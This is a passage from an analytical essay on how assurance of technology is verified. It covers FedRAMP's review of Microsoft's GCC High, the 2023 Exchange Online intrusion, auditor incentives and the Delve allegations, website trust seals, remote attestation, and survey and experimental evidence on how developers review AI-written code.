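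FedRAMP's reviewers wanted diagrams showing how data moved through each part of GCC High and where it was encrypted, since anyone who intercepts unencrypted data can read it. Microsoft said this was too difficult, so the reviewers asked it to start with Exchange Online, the email service. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where the data was encrypted and decrypted. Reviewers told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail. FedRAMP gave Microsoft a template, but the diagrams were still inadequate.

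By October 2023, the review had lasted more than three years, but FedRAMP had spent only 480 hours on it, about twelve weeks' work for one person. It had held 18 technical sessions and still lacked the diagrams. FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review and told Microsoft that it would have to start again if it wanted approval. One reviewer told the Justice Department that whenever the team had managed to see inside part of the system, it had found a problem.

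Microsoft and the Justice Department both wanted the decision changed. Melinda Rogers had approved GCC High for the department in 2020 and had since become its chief information officer. At a meeting that December, she backed Microsoft's representative, John Bergin, who argued that FedRAMP should accept what the department and the assessor had already found. Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025 and told ProPublica that the hiring was unrelated to her decisions about GCC High.

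In 2024 a new FedRAMP director restarted the review with a different team, which got through only two of GCC High's many services, Exchange Online and Teams. The team found fundamental problems in how Microsoft looked for weaknesses and how quickly it fixed them, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024 because, according to a summary of the team's findings, refusing "would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H". FedRAMP attached conditions for continued oversight and warned agencies of unknown risks in a cover report.

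Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided comprehensive documentation, had fixed problems where it could, and had never received the team's critical finding. Bergin conceded that something was always missing from the diagrams but blamed FedRAMP for not setting a standard for them. He called its requests a "rock fetching exercise". The General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP, did not answer questions about GCC High. It said FedRAMP's role is to make sure agencies have enough information to judge the risks, not to decide whether a service is secure enough.

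None of this proves that GCC High is insecure, and Bergin may have been right about the lack of a standard. But two people who had helped build cloud services for federal customers told ProPublica that Microsoft's own engineers had struggled to map its products, which were built on decades-old code. If they are right, Microsoft didn't provide the answer mainly because it couldn't produce it.

Microsoft was also using engineers based in China to maintain the department's systems, although the department's rules barred people who weren't US citizens from that work unless they had a waiver. According to a Justice Department employee, officials learned about the engineers from an earlier ProPublica investigation. Microsoft acknowledged that its written security plan for GCC High hadn't mentioned foreign engineers, but said it had told Justice officials about them before 2020. It has since ended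 the practice.

### Lock-in

Cloud customers are easily locked in. An agency that leaves a cloud service has to move its data, retrain its staff, rewrite any software connected to the service, and probably pay for the old and new services together for a while. If leaving would cost $5 million and the agency plans five years ahead, it will put up with faults that cost it almost $1 million a year rather than switch, which gives the supplier less reason to fix them.

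Lock-in can also decide the outcome of a review. Suppose ten agencies would each gain 2 from a new service, but its unknown risks have an expected cost of 30 to the government as a whole. The total gain is 20, so the reviewer should refuse. Now suppose n agencies moved to the service during the review, and each would have to spend 5 to leave. Refusing then costs 20 + 5n, which is more than 30 once three agencies have moved. The reviewer should now approve the service, although nobody has learned anything new about it.

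FedRAMP's rules allowed this by letting agencies deploy GCC High during the review. The Justice Department's approval got the product listed as "in process" on a government website, and other agencies took the approval as a sign that GCC High met federal standards. Microsoft also sold it to defence contractors such as Boeing. A supplier can gain from a slow review like this, though ProPublica's account does not show that Microsoft stalled on purpose. Bergin complained that the delay was holding back sales.

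By late 2024, authorising GCC High may have been the best choice left. The Justice Department regarded the cloud as an improvement on the government's old data centres, and refusing authorisation would have forced several agencies to move sensitive records in a hurry. Authorisation at least let FedRAMP set conditions, but enforcing them requires staff and money. The Trump administration then cut FedRAMP to roughly two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade.

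### The 2023 Exchange Online intrusion

FedRAMP had already authorised GCC, the cheaper version of Microsoft's government cloud, when Chinese hackers known as Storm-0558 broke into it in 2023. The hackers had a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016, which let them forge tokens, the small pieces of signed data that users receive when they log in. The email service lets in anyone whose token has a valid signature.

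This key should have worked only for consumer accounts, and Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021 but delayed doing so. A flaw in Microsoft's systems also let tokens signed with the key open business and government accounts. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the key and the flaw together gave access to essentially any Exchange Online account. The board, a US panel of officials and private experts, counted 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, among the victims. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

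The State Department's security staff, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion. They noticed odd activity in the department's mail systems on 15 June 2023. The next day they received several alerts from a rule they had written, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, which analysed a log of mailbox access. The alerts could have been harmless, as earlier ones had been, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft. Microsoft discovered the forged tokens ten days later.

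The department could read that log only because it paid for a premium licence. Customers with ordinary licences couldn't have written the same rule, however skilled their staff were. Microsoft was in effect charging customers extra for the evidence they needed to catch Microsoft's own failures. The State Department's licence also benefited other customers, because Microsoft found the other 21 organisations by investigating the department's report. A customer deciding whether to buy the licence has little reason to count that benefit to others.

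The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Other cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked. In September 2023 Microsoft published a post giving a likely explanation of how the hackers had obtained the key. It told the board in November that the post was inaccurate, but didn't correct it until March 2024, after repeated questions. Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key. The board recommended that cloud suppliers provide basic security logs at no extra charge, and that the government be able to order special reviews of authorised services after serious incidents.

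### Auditors paid by the companies they examine

GCC High's assessors apparently had doubts they left out of their official reports. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that in 2020 two firms hired by Microsoft, Coalfire and Kratos, privately admitted that they couldn't get the information they needed to assess it properly. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to pass on criticism confidentially if they were unwilling to raise it with the clients who paid them. Coalfire declined to comment. Kratos said that it stood by its assessment, that Microsoft had submitted all the required diagrams, and that it would never approve a product it could not fully vet.

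An auditor can have a financial incentive to issue an undeserved clean report. Suppose it earns a profit of $10,000 a year from a client and expects to keep the client for five more years. A critical report would send the client to a more lenient firm and cost the auditor $50,000. If an undeserved clean report has a 1% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the auditor $1 million, the expected penalty is only $10,000. The clean report is more profitable unless the chance of exposure is above 5%, and the chance may well be lower than that when buyers can't judge a product's quality even after using it.

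GSA told ProPublica that the arrangement creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors who meet ethical standards. Many auditors surely meet them, and they also have licences and reputations to lose. But a client looking for an easy audit only has to find one lax auditor.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve, founded in 2023 by Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and other audits. It promised to do in days what used to take months and soon reached a valuation of $300 million. In March 2026 an anonymous former client writing as DeepDelver accused the company of faking the evidence (*Delve*, 2026).

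DeepDelver says the platform came filled with records of board meetings, security exercises and other events that had never happened, and clients only had to accept them. The post also alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that compliant audit firms signed them. Delve first asked DeepDelver's employer for $15,000. When the employer mentioned a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and added a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a client's systems. Even if everything else had been free, $6,000 would have paid only $30 an hour for the test. DeepDelver says the client got only an automated scan.

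The main documentary evidence is a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft reports. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 drafts and found the same sentence about security software in 493 of them. Some drafts contained test results and a final verdict although the client had not yet described its company. All 259 Type II drafts listed the same four controls as untestable, one of them on the grounds that the client had made no significant changes to key staff during the audit period.

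If each of the 259 companies had a 99% chance of keeping the same key staff, the chance that all of them did would be 0.99^259, or about 7%. With a 90% chance each, it would be about one in 700 billion. Somebody almost certainly copied that conclusion from a template. But these were drafts, and it matters more whether auditors tested anything and corrected the text before signing.

In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve said that it only supplied draft reports, using templates from auditors, and that independent, licensed auditors then tested the controls and issued the final versions. It added that standard frameworks naturally produce similar wording, and that its ready-made minutes and forms were starting points for clients to edit. Similar wording is normal in descriptions of controls, but it is harder to explain in test results, especially when the results were written before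 the tests.

In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, published in April, Kaushik blamed a smear campaign that he said relied on fabricated claims and data stolen in a cyberattack. He also conceded that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short" of its own standard. The company dropped some audit firms, offered customers free new audits, and halted all automation involving auditors' work. By then, the start-up investor Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

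Lema reports that AICPA has promised to act against any member found to have broken professional standards in the affair. AICPA has also told peer reviewers to look for the risks that come with high volumes of SOC 2 work, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. The claims against Delve were still allegations in May 2026, when *The Delve Scandal* (2026), advice to buyers from the law firm Jackson Lewis, warned against treating a SOC 2 report as a formality.

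DeepDelver's account of what happened after the audit is only one client's story, but it suggests that some buyers treat the report that way. Quite a few large companies never opened it. Others sent questionnaires, and Delve's software filled in answers that DeepDelver knew to be false. The client kept quiet, then lost several deals when stricter buyers asked for proof. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) adds that if such certificates are flawed, liability may fall on the companies that relied on them.

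### When certified websites were worse

A certificate is informative only if trustworthy suppliers get it more often than untrustworthy ones. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested this on the seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors, the best known of which came from TRUSTe. Edelman assessed about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's automated systems signed up to sites with new email addresses, counted the junk mail that followed, and installed programs to check them for spyware.

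| | Untrustworthy | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sites with TRUSTe's seal** | 50 | 924 | 5.4% |
| **Sites without it** | 13,148 | 528,457 | 2.5% |

Untrustworthy sites were also more than twice as likely as trustworthy ones to have the seal (about 1 in 264, compared with 1 in 591), so a visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less on seeing the seal.

Sites with seals tended to be more complex, which gave them more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests and may explain some of the difference. The difference shrank but remained when Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms. TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every site had to make changes before getting it. TRUSTe's rules mainly concerned privacy, so a site could follow them and still flood people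 with email. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Still, most visitors probably took the seal to mean that a site was safe, and by that standard it misled them.

TRUSTe relied mostly on what applicants said about themselves. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and had found that none of the 3,416 complaints since January 2003 required a member to change anything. Its members also seem to have become less trustworthy over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. Sites that bought the seal later could benefit from the reputation of earlier members.

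A rival seal, BBBOnLine, did better. Only 3 of its 287 sites, or 1%, were untrustworthy, although with numbers this small the difference from uncertified sites could be chance. BBBOnLine also charged the sites it certified, so charging them doesn't by itself make a certificate worthless. Unlike its rival, it examined applicants in detail. This was slow, and when Edelman checked, BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants and had issued only 631 certificates, far fewer than its rival. It later closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined.

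Web seals were cheaper and less thorough than SOC 2 audits, so Edelman's percentages don't apply to cloud suppliers. Repeating the study for SOC 2 would require an independent measure of which suppliers are secure. SiteAdvisor could test websites from outside, but outsiders can't test most of what happens inside a cloud service.

### Technical evidence in place of an auditor's word

Some cloud suppliers can now give customers direct evidence of what their machines are running. Remote attestation works like this:

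1. The supplier publishes the fingerprint of its software, a short number calculated from the whole program. Changing any part of the program gives a different fingerprint.
2. When the distant machine starts, protected circuitry in it calculates the fingerprint of the software that it loads.
3. The customer sends a random number. The chip signs the number and the fingerprint together, using a secret key that only genuine chips of that kind hold.
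4. The customer's computer checks the signature and compares the two fingerprints. The random number stops the supplier from replaying an old answer.

In confidential computing, the processor also encrypts the memory that the customer's program uses, so the supplier's administrators can't read it. The customer sends its data only after attestation succeeds. If GCC High had worked this way throughout, it would have mattered less where Microsoft's engineers were based.

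The customer must still trust the chipmaker, and must trust that nobody has physically tampered with the chip, even though the supplier keeps the machine in its own building. In an attack called TEE.fail, published in October 2025, academics used equipment costing less than $1,000 to monitor the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted keys that Intel's chips use for attestation, which would let someone forge the signed answer. Chipmakers generally say they don't design these products to withstand such physical attacks.

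A matching fingerprint is also of little use if the customer doesn't know what the program does. A supplier could even prepare a version with a backdoor for one customer and show its fingerprint only to that customer. This is harder if the supplier has to enter every release in a public log that nobody can secretly alter, and the customer's computer won't interact with software that isn't in the log.

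Such a log combines the fingerprints in pairs, then repeatedly combines the results in pairs until one summary number remains. Altering any old entry would change the summary. To prove that a release is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring number at each level, so a proof for a log of a million releases needs only about 20 numbers. A dishonest operator could still show different logs to different customers, so outside parties need to compare the summaries. Someone also has to examine the releases themselves, because the log doesn't check them for backdoors.

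Apple combines these methods in Private Cloud Compute, which has handled some AI requests from its devices since 2024. An iPhone sends data only to servers whose software is in a public log, and Apple publishes the compiled software so that outsiders can reverse-engineer it, as researchers did with Juniper's.

| Evidence | What it can show | What the customer still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| **SOC 2 Type II report** | The listed controls worked in the cases the auditor tested | The auditor, and everything the list leaves out |
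| **Remote attestation** | Which software the machine loaded | The chip, and the quality of the software |
| **Confidential computing** | The supplier's administrators cannot read the data in memory | The chip's design, and that nobody has tampered with it |
| **Public release log** | Everyone can see every release that customers' computers will accept | That someone examines the releases and compares copies of the log |

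Attestation alone would not have stopped the 2023 intrusion. It would have confirmed that Microsoft's servers were running Microsoft's software, but that software had a flaw that made it accept the wrong key. Finding such a flaw requires understanding the software, which is much easier for a small service built to be inspected than for one that its own engineers have trouble mapping.

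## What developers say about AI-written code and whether they check it

Unlike customers of a closed library or cloud service, who usually can't look inside it, developers who use a coding agent can at least read the source code it writes. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from surveys, most of them run by companies that sell products to developers.

### The Stack Overflow survey

Stack Overflow runs a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), published in October, drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries. The company promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so the respondents are volunteers and not a random sample, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out. This may tilt the results against AI, because programmers who ask an AI instead of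 visiting the site are less likely to see the survey. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% said they now visited the site less for simple questions.

Among respondents who use coding assistants or agents, 73% use them every day. According to the results page, 80% of all respondents used AI for at least an hour a day. But according to the blog post, what appear to be the same figures cover only people who use AI daily, so 80% is probably too high for developers in general.

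About 14,300 people, fewer than half of those who took part, answered the question on trust:

| When the respondent trusts AI output at work | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or does not use AI | 0.5% |

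Only about one in fifteen developers trusts AI with important decisions. Stack Overflow announced that more than 87% had some trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year", but it counted all four answers that express any trust, including trust for low-risk tasks only.

The 2025 survey had instead asked how far developers trusted the accuracy of AI output, on a scale from high trust to high distrust. A developer who finds that AI code is wrong one time in four, but can spot the mistake within a minute, might well have reported distrusting its accuracy in 2025. In 2026 the same developer, with the same experience, could report trusting AI when its output is easy to verify, and would count towards the 87%.

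Sources differ even on how many developers trusted AI in 2025. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) put trust at 29%, down from 40%, while the 2026 results page gives 31%. Briefly's *DORA Report Finds AI Is an Amplifier in Software Development*, a news summary, gives 33%, with 46% distrusting AI's accuracy. Trust seems to have fallen, to 23%, if only the 2026 respondents who trust AI for many tasks are counted. The two surveys can't show whether trust rose or fell. A question on general attitudes to AI tools changed less between the surveys, and the favourable share rose only from 60% to 62%.

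The respondents may also have changed. The 2025 survey had over 49,000 responses (Stack Overflow, 2025). According to Our World in Data, the 2026 survey asked about AI tools or agents "in your role at work", while earlier surveys asked about the development process. The 2026 survey also stopped asking whether people were developers by profession, so Our World in Data instead used those who create code as a primary part of their job.

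Stack Overflow sells companies access to its archive of human-written answers, which it advertises as a way to improve AI's performance and increase trust in AI. The company therefore benefits if developers use AI heavily but believe that AI needs human knowledge. On its survey results page, it stresses that 93% of respondents want AI to cite its sources. That figure includes the 14% who called this only "somewhat important".

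Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), a smaller survey, found that 47% of weekly AI users named lack of trust as a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 38% of daily users. Daily use may build trust, or people who trust AI may use it more often.

### Other surveys by companies that sell developer tools

DORA, a Google research programme on software teams, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in 2025 (Salva, 2025, *How are developers using AI?*). Of these, 90% used AI at work and more than 80% thought it had made them more productive, though 30% had little or no trust in the code it wrote (Google Cloud, 2025).

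In TechTarget's (2025) comparison of these answers with the previous year's, the share with little or no trust in AI fell from 39.2% to 30%, but the share who trusted it at least somewhat also fell, from 87.9% to 70%. The two figures for 2024 add up to 127.1%, so some people must have been counted in both, probably those who trusted AI "a little". If the 39.2% is right, about 61% trusted AI at least somewhat in 2024, and that share rose by nine points.

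*State of AI-assisted Software Development* (Kim and Harvey, 2025) lists GitHub and GitLab among Google's partners in the 2025 research. All three companies sell AI coding tools.

JetBrains sells programming tools, including one that builds and tests software automatically. In its 2026 report on such systems, 48.8% of organisations used AI for at least one related task, such as reviewing code or finding out why a build had failed, but only 8% ran AI steps directly within a build or test. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* that teams using AI also complained that the volume of generated changes slowed reviews and made reliability hard to assess. JetBrains' *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025) drew on a separate survey of 24,534 developers. The company weighted the answers to correct for its own customers being more likely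 to respond, but conceded that some of this bias may remain.

The most quoted figures on checking come from Sonar, whose main product, SonarQube, inspects code automatically. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) covers 1,149 people who answered online in October 2025 and had used AI at work in the previous year. Sonar invited both its own user community and developers at large (Sonar, 2026). It announced in a press release that 96% of developers don't fully trust AI's output, "Yet Only 48% Verify It".

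Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from complete disagreement to complete agreement. Only 4% completely agreed that they trusted AI code to be functionally correct, and Sonar's 96% figure includes everyone else. For the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it", however, Sonar counted only the 48% who completely agreed, twelve times the share who completely agreed that they trusted the code. Another 27% somewhat agreed, and 14% disagreed.

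Even if everyone who always checks AI-written code also lacks full trust in it, at least 48% of respondents neither fully trust the code nor fully agree that they always check it. But a developer who checks 99 changes out of 100 could answer honestly and still be in that group. Committing a change also only records it in the project's history, often before code review. *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually* (Daws, 2026) reports that manual checks still determine what reaches live products.

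The press made the result sound worse. ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'* reported that nearly half of developers don't check AI code, and that 38% blamed the time it takes. The 38% of developers in Sonar's survey had said only that reviewing AI code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's, not that this was why they skipped checks. Another 27% said it takes less effort.

Sonar sells automatic code checking, so it benefits from the belief that people aren't checking enough. Its report ends with several pages on its SonarQube product, including the finding that 7% of non-users said AI had made outages more frequent, compared with 4% of users. This is weak evidence that SonarQube caused the difference, because firms that buy a checking tool may also be more careful in other ways.

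### Reviewers' standards for people and for AI

University researchers with no product to sell asked more precise questions. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people from 31 countries who review code. The researchers recruited them by emailing developers from public software projects, some of which had received pull requests from agents, and by advertising on LinkedIn. About half the respondents had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. Each respondent answered matching questions about pull requests written by people and those written mainly by AI, so the survey compares answers from the same people.

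Before looking closely at a change, 53% of respondents had high or very high trust in human code, and 16% had that much trust in AI code. Most (65%) trusted AI code less than human code, while 24% trusted the two equally and 11% trusted AI code more. When asked directly, 61% said they needed more evidence before approving an AI pull request.

They also wanted different evidence for AI code. The most common reason to approve human code was that tests covered the risky behaviour (41%). For AI code, tests were enough for only 24%, and 55% wanted to reason through all the critical cases themselves. One explanation is that an agent often writes the tests as well as the code. If it misunderstands the task, it can make the same mistake in both, and the tests will pass.

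The researchers then asked what reviewers do when part of a change is probably fine but they can't verify it in time:

| Usual response | Human pull request | AI pull request |
|---|---|---|
| **Block it until someone resolves the doubt** | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| **Ask for specific evidence** | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| **Ask another reviewer** | 11.0% | 16.5% |
| **Approve it and record the doubt** | 19.8% | 5.5% |
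| **It varies** | 5.0% | 5.4% |

In the comments, reviewers often complained that AI misses a project's context, or that its code looks right but isn't. Some wished they had a person to question. One wrote, "With AI-generated code there's no author intent to appeal to". The share of reviewers who would pause a review because nobody clearly owned the change rose from 15% to 29%.

Reviewers held AI code to stricter standards than human code, but they selected about three ways of verifying difficult logic for each. For AI code they relied less on explanations and more on running or inspecting tests, and 21% would rewrite part of the logic themselves, compared with 11% for human code.

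The survey has weaknesses that could exaggerate the differences. The human version of each question always came first, with the AI version on the same page, so respondents could tell that the researchers were looking for a contrast. Respondents may also have pictured a trusted colleague's small fix for one version and a stranger's large change for the other. The answers are also self-reports, and reviewers may be less strict in practice when they are busy.

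### What reviewers do when tested

Duma and colleagues found that many agent-written pull requests in public projects get no human review. In those cases, reviewers who distrust AI code can't block it because they never look at it.

Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, gave 385 developers a set of code changes to review, including a proposed revision to accept or reject. The revision was correct for some participants and wrong for others. The researchers also varied whether the code was simple or complex, and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI.

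Reviewers accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect, and the researchers found no evidence that it changed the effect of complexity.

This seems to contradict the survey, in which authorship mattered a great deal. Reviewers may believe they are stricter with AI code than they really are. Another explanation, from Rahman and colleagues, is that a label is only a small part of what distinguishes AI pull requests in practice. A real reviewer may know the human author's record, or may be looking at an AI change so large that it is hard to follow. The experiment deliberately removed those differences. Failing to find an effect also doesn't prove there is none, and earlier experiments on labels had mixed results.

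The finding on complexity is worrying whichever explanation is right. Reviewers who plan to reason through every critical case will find that hardest in complex code, and reviewers in the experiment were more likely to let mistakes through when the code was complex.

### How well developers judge their own work

In 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that experienced developers misjudged how AI affected their speed. Sixteen developers did 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

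That result is out of date as a measure of the tools. METR began a larger trial later in 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, although both estimates were uncertain enough to include no gain. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers had kept some tasks out of the trial that they didn't want to do without AI, and AI would probably have helped most with those.

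The developers' misjudgement in the first trial still matters for reading surveys, because most claims about productivity also rely on self-assessment. In a survey by Atlassian, which sells project management software, the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). The tools improved over that year, so the real savings are unlikely to have shrunk this much. Respondents may have used a different baseline, or their earlier estimates may have been too high.

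It is harder for developers to judge how much time AI saved them than to report whether they checked its code, because they have to imagine how long the work would have taken without it. But one developer may use "check" to mean reading every line, and another to mean running the program once. People can also be overconfident in their code. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment with 47 participants in which those who had an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure.

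### Why developers use code they don't trust

Using an untrusted tool can be sensible if its mistakes are easy to catch. Suppose a developer needs 60 minutes to write a function by hand. An agent takes 5 minutes but gets it wrong 30% of the time, in which case the developer has to write it by hand. If checking takes 10 minutes and always catches a mistake, the expected time with the agent is 5 + 10 + 0.3 × 60 = 33 minutes, which saves the developer almost half the time.

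If checking takes 50 minutes instead, the expected time rises to 73 minutes, and writing the function by hand is quicker. But the developer has another option, which is to skip the check. Suppose a mistake that gets through costs the equivalent of 300 minutes, counting everyone it harms. The developer's best choice then depends on their borne share of that cost:

| Borne share | Expected cost of skipping the check | If checking takes 10 minutes | If checking takes 50 minutes |
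|---|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 95 minutes | Use AI and check | Write by hand |
| **50%** | 50 minutes | Use AI and check | Use AI and skip the check |
| **10%** | 14 minutes | Use AI and skip the check | Use AI and skip the check |

The Stack Overflow answers suggest that developers rely on AI mainly where they can easily check its work. Nearly half of respondents trust it when they can easily verify the output. When they develop with AI, 67% use it to write code in areas they know well, and only 20% use it to deploy, run or repair live systems. Developers who use AI heavily but trust it little are therefore not necessarily careless.

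However, developers may be wrong about which code is easy to verify. In Sonar's survey, 61% agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable. The calculation above assumes that a check always catches a mistake, but the experiment by Singh and colleagues suggests that checks get worse as code gets more complex. "Easily verify" also usually means confirming that the code does its job, which does not rule out a backdoor.

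Pressure from employers would make skipping checks more attractive. If a company orders its engineers to use AI or to double their output, as some have, an hour spent checking counts against the engineer. A developer can know how to check the code properly and still not do it. In Sonar's survey, 58% of respondents said their teams used AI for business-critical or mission-critical services. Those teams may check such code more carefully, but the survey didn't compare how often people checked critical and lower-risk code.

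Sensible reliance best explains what developers say, but the surveys can't show how many skipped checks come from pressure or carelessness. To distinguish these causes, researchers would need to follow individual code changes and record who read them, how long that took and how much damage a mistake would have done. If developers are choosing sensibly, they should mostly skip checks where a mistake would do little damage. If pressure is the cause, they should check less when their employer raises its targets, even on code where a mistake would do a lot of damage.

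## What happens when AI output grows faster than the capacity to review it

Skipping a check can be sensible for a developer who is short of time. Catalini and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. They argue that AI keeps getting cheaper to run, while checking its work still takes the time of experienced people, who are scarce. As the gap between the cost of running AI and the cost of checking its work grows, they expect firms to use more unchecked work.

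### The cost of doing a task and the cost of checking it

The model compares two costs for every task. The cost to automate is what a firm pays to have AI do the task:

cost to automate = H / (K × (A + P))

H stands for how complicated the task is, K for computing power, A for public knowledge and P for the firm's private knowledge, such as its records of unusual cases. Doubling computing power halves the cost.

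The cost to verify is what the firm pays to have a person check the result:

cost to verify = w × t / S

Here w is the checker's wage, t is the time a mistake takes to show, and S is the checker's experience. More experience shortens the check because an experienced checker can often foresee a problem instead of waiting for it to happen.

The firm gives a task to AI if automating it costs less than the wage it would pay a person. It checks the result only if checking costs less than the most it will pay for a check.

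Suppose a task needs $1 of computing, and checking the result takes two hours at $100 an hour. The check costs $200, but the budget is $150, so the firm uses the result unchecked. An expert who works twice as fast at the same hourly rate could check it for $100, and the firm would then pay for the check. If the expert charges $250 an hour, the check costs $250, which again exceeds the budget. Hiring faster checkers makes checking cheaper only if their hourly pay rises by a smaller percentage than their speed.

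How much a firm will spend on checking depends on the share of the damage it bears. If the task has a 10% chance of doing $5,000 of damage and the firm bears 30% of it, a check that always catches the failure is worth 0.1 × $5,000 × 0.3 = $150 to the firm. A firm that bore all the damage would pay up to $500, so it would hire even the $250 expert.

The two comparisons sort tasks into four zones:

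| | The firm can afford to check | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is cheaper than a person** | Safe industrial zone, such as a short piece of code | Runaway risk zone, such as a huge codebase that nobody has time to read |
| **A person is cheaper than AI** | Human artisan zone, such as mending a leaking pipe | Pure tacit zone, such as judging who should run a company |

Catalini and colleagues also define a measurability gap: the share of tasks that AI can do more cheaply than people, minus the share that people can afford to check. If AI is cheaper for 70 tasks out of 100 and people can afford to check 50, the gap is 20 points. But if only 35 of those 50 are among AI's 70 tasks, the other 35 AI tasks go unchecked. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the danger depends on the size of the runaway risk zone rather than on the gap.

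### Whether checking has to stay human

The model's main prediction is that the runaway risk zone will grow, because computing power can expand much faster than human experience. But some results are far easier to check than to produce, and AI can produce any number of those without creating much of a backlog. Catalini and colleagues give new mathematical proofs as an example.

In the model, checking is also human work partly by definition. Once someone turns a check into a measurement, such as an automated test, it counts as machine work, and human checking is whatever remains. So we can't use the model to predict how much will remain, and good tests could make that amount quite small.

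Firms can also have AI check AI. In Catalini and colleagues' model, this pushes the cost of checking towards zero, but they call it an illusion because an AI checker may have the same blind spots as the AI that did the work. Suppose an agent gets 10% of tasks wrong. A checker that misses a fifth of those mistakes leaves 2% of the results wrong. A checker trained on the same data as the agent, which misses four-fifths of them, leaves 8% wrong, while the firm believes that everything has passed a check. Catalini and colleagues assume that shared blind spots have a large effect, but researchers would have to measure it.

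Two other assumptions make the outlook seem worse than it may be. The formula calculates the cost of a check by multiplying an hourly wage by the full time a mistake takes to show. At $100 an hour, checking an investment that takes three years to succeed or fail would cost about $2.6 million. Catalini and colleagues justify this by saying that the checker remains responsible for the outcome throughout. But the checker can do other work during those years, and the cost of being responsible should depend on how much money is at stake, which the formula leaves out.

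In the model, unchecked AI work also adds nothing to useful output, even when it is correct. A firm whose unchecked code works 95% of the time would count that code as useful. The model is more useful for explaining why a firm might skip checks than for predicting how much harm would follow.

### One company's order to double its output

He and colleagues studied what happened to review at the software company that ordered its engineers to double their merged pull requests. The company has several hundred engineers and doesn't limit their use of AI. Its chief technology officer emailed the order in June 2025 and set a deadline of twelve months. The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and logs of who used AI and how much.

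Developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in each developer's output after starting with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed. Suppose one developer starts using AI and goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26, while those colleagues go from 20 to 22. The estimated effect of AI is an increase of about 18% (26/22).

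By this method, starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 12%, and the gain grew with use, reaching about 46% by April 2026. Observed output per active developer rose by 109%, but much of that increase came in early 2026 among users and non-users alike, and the comparison can't isolate how much of it was due to AI. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces.

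The number of people reviewing code did not keep up:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Pull requests (early 2025 = 1)** | 1 | 3.1 |
| **Reviewers** | 1 | 1.5 |
| **Pull requests per reviewer** | 1 | 2.0 |
| **Share with a human review** | 89% | 68% |
| **Share with an automated review** | about 19% | about 84% |
| **Share with a written comment from a human reviewer** | about 39% | about 21% |

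People were reviewing more pull requests than before, even though they reviewed a smaller share of them. For every 100 pull requests at the start there were about 310 at the end. The number that a person reviewed rose from 89 to about 211, and the number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65. But the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.
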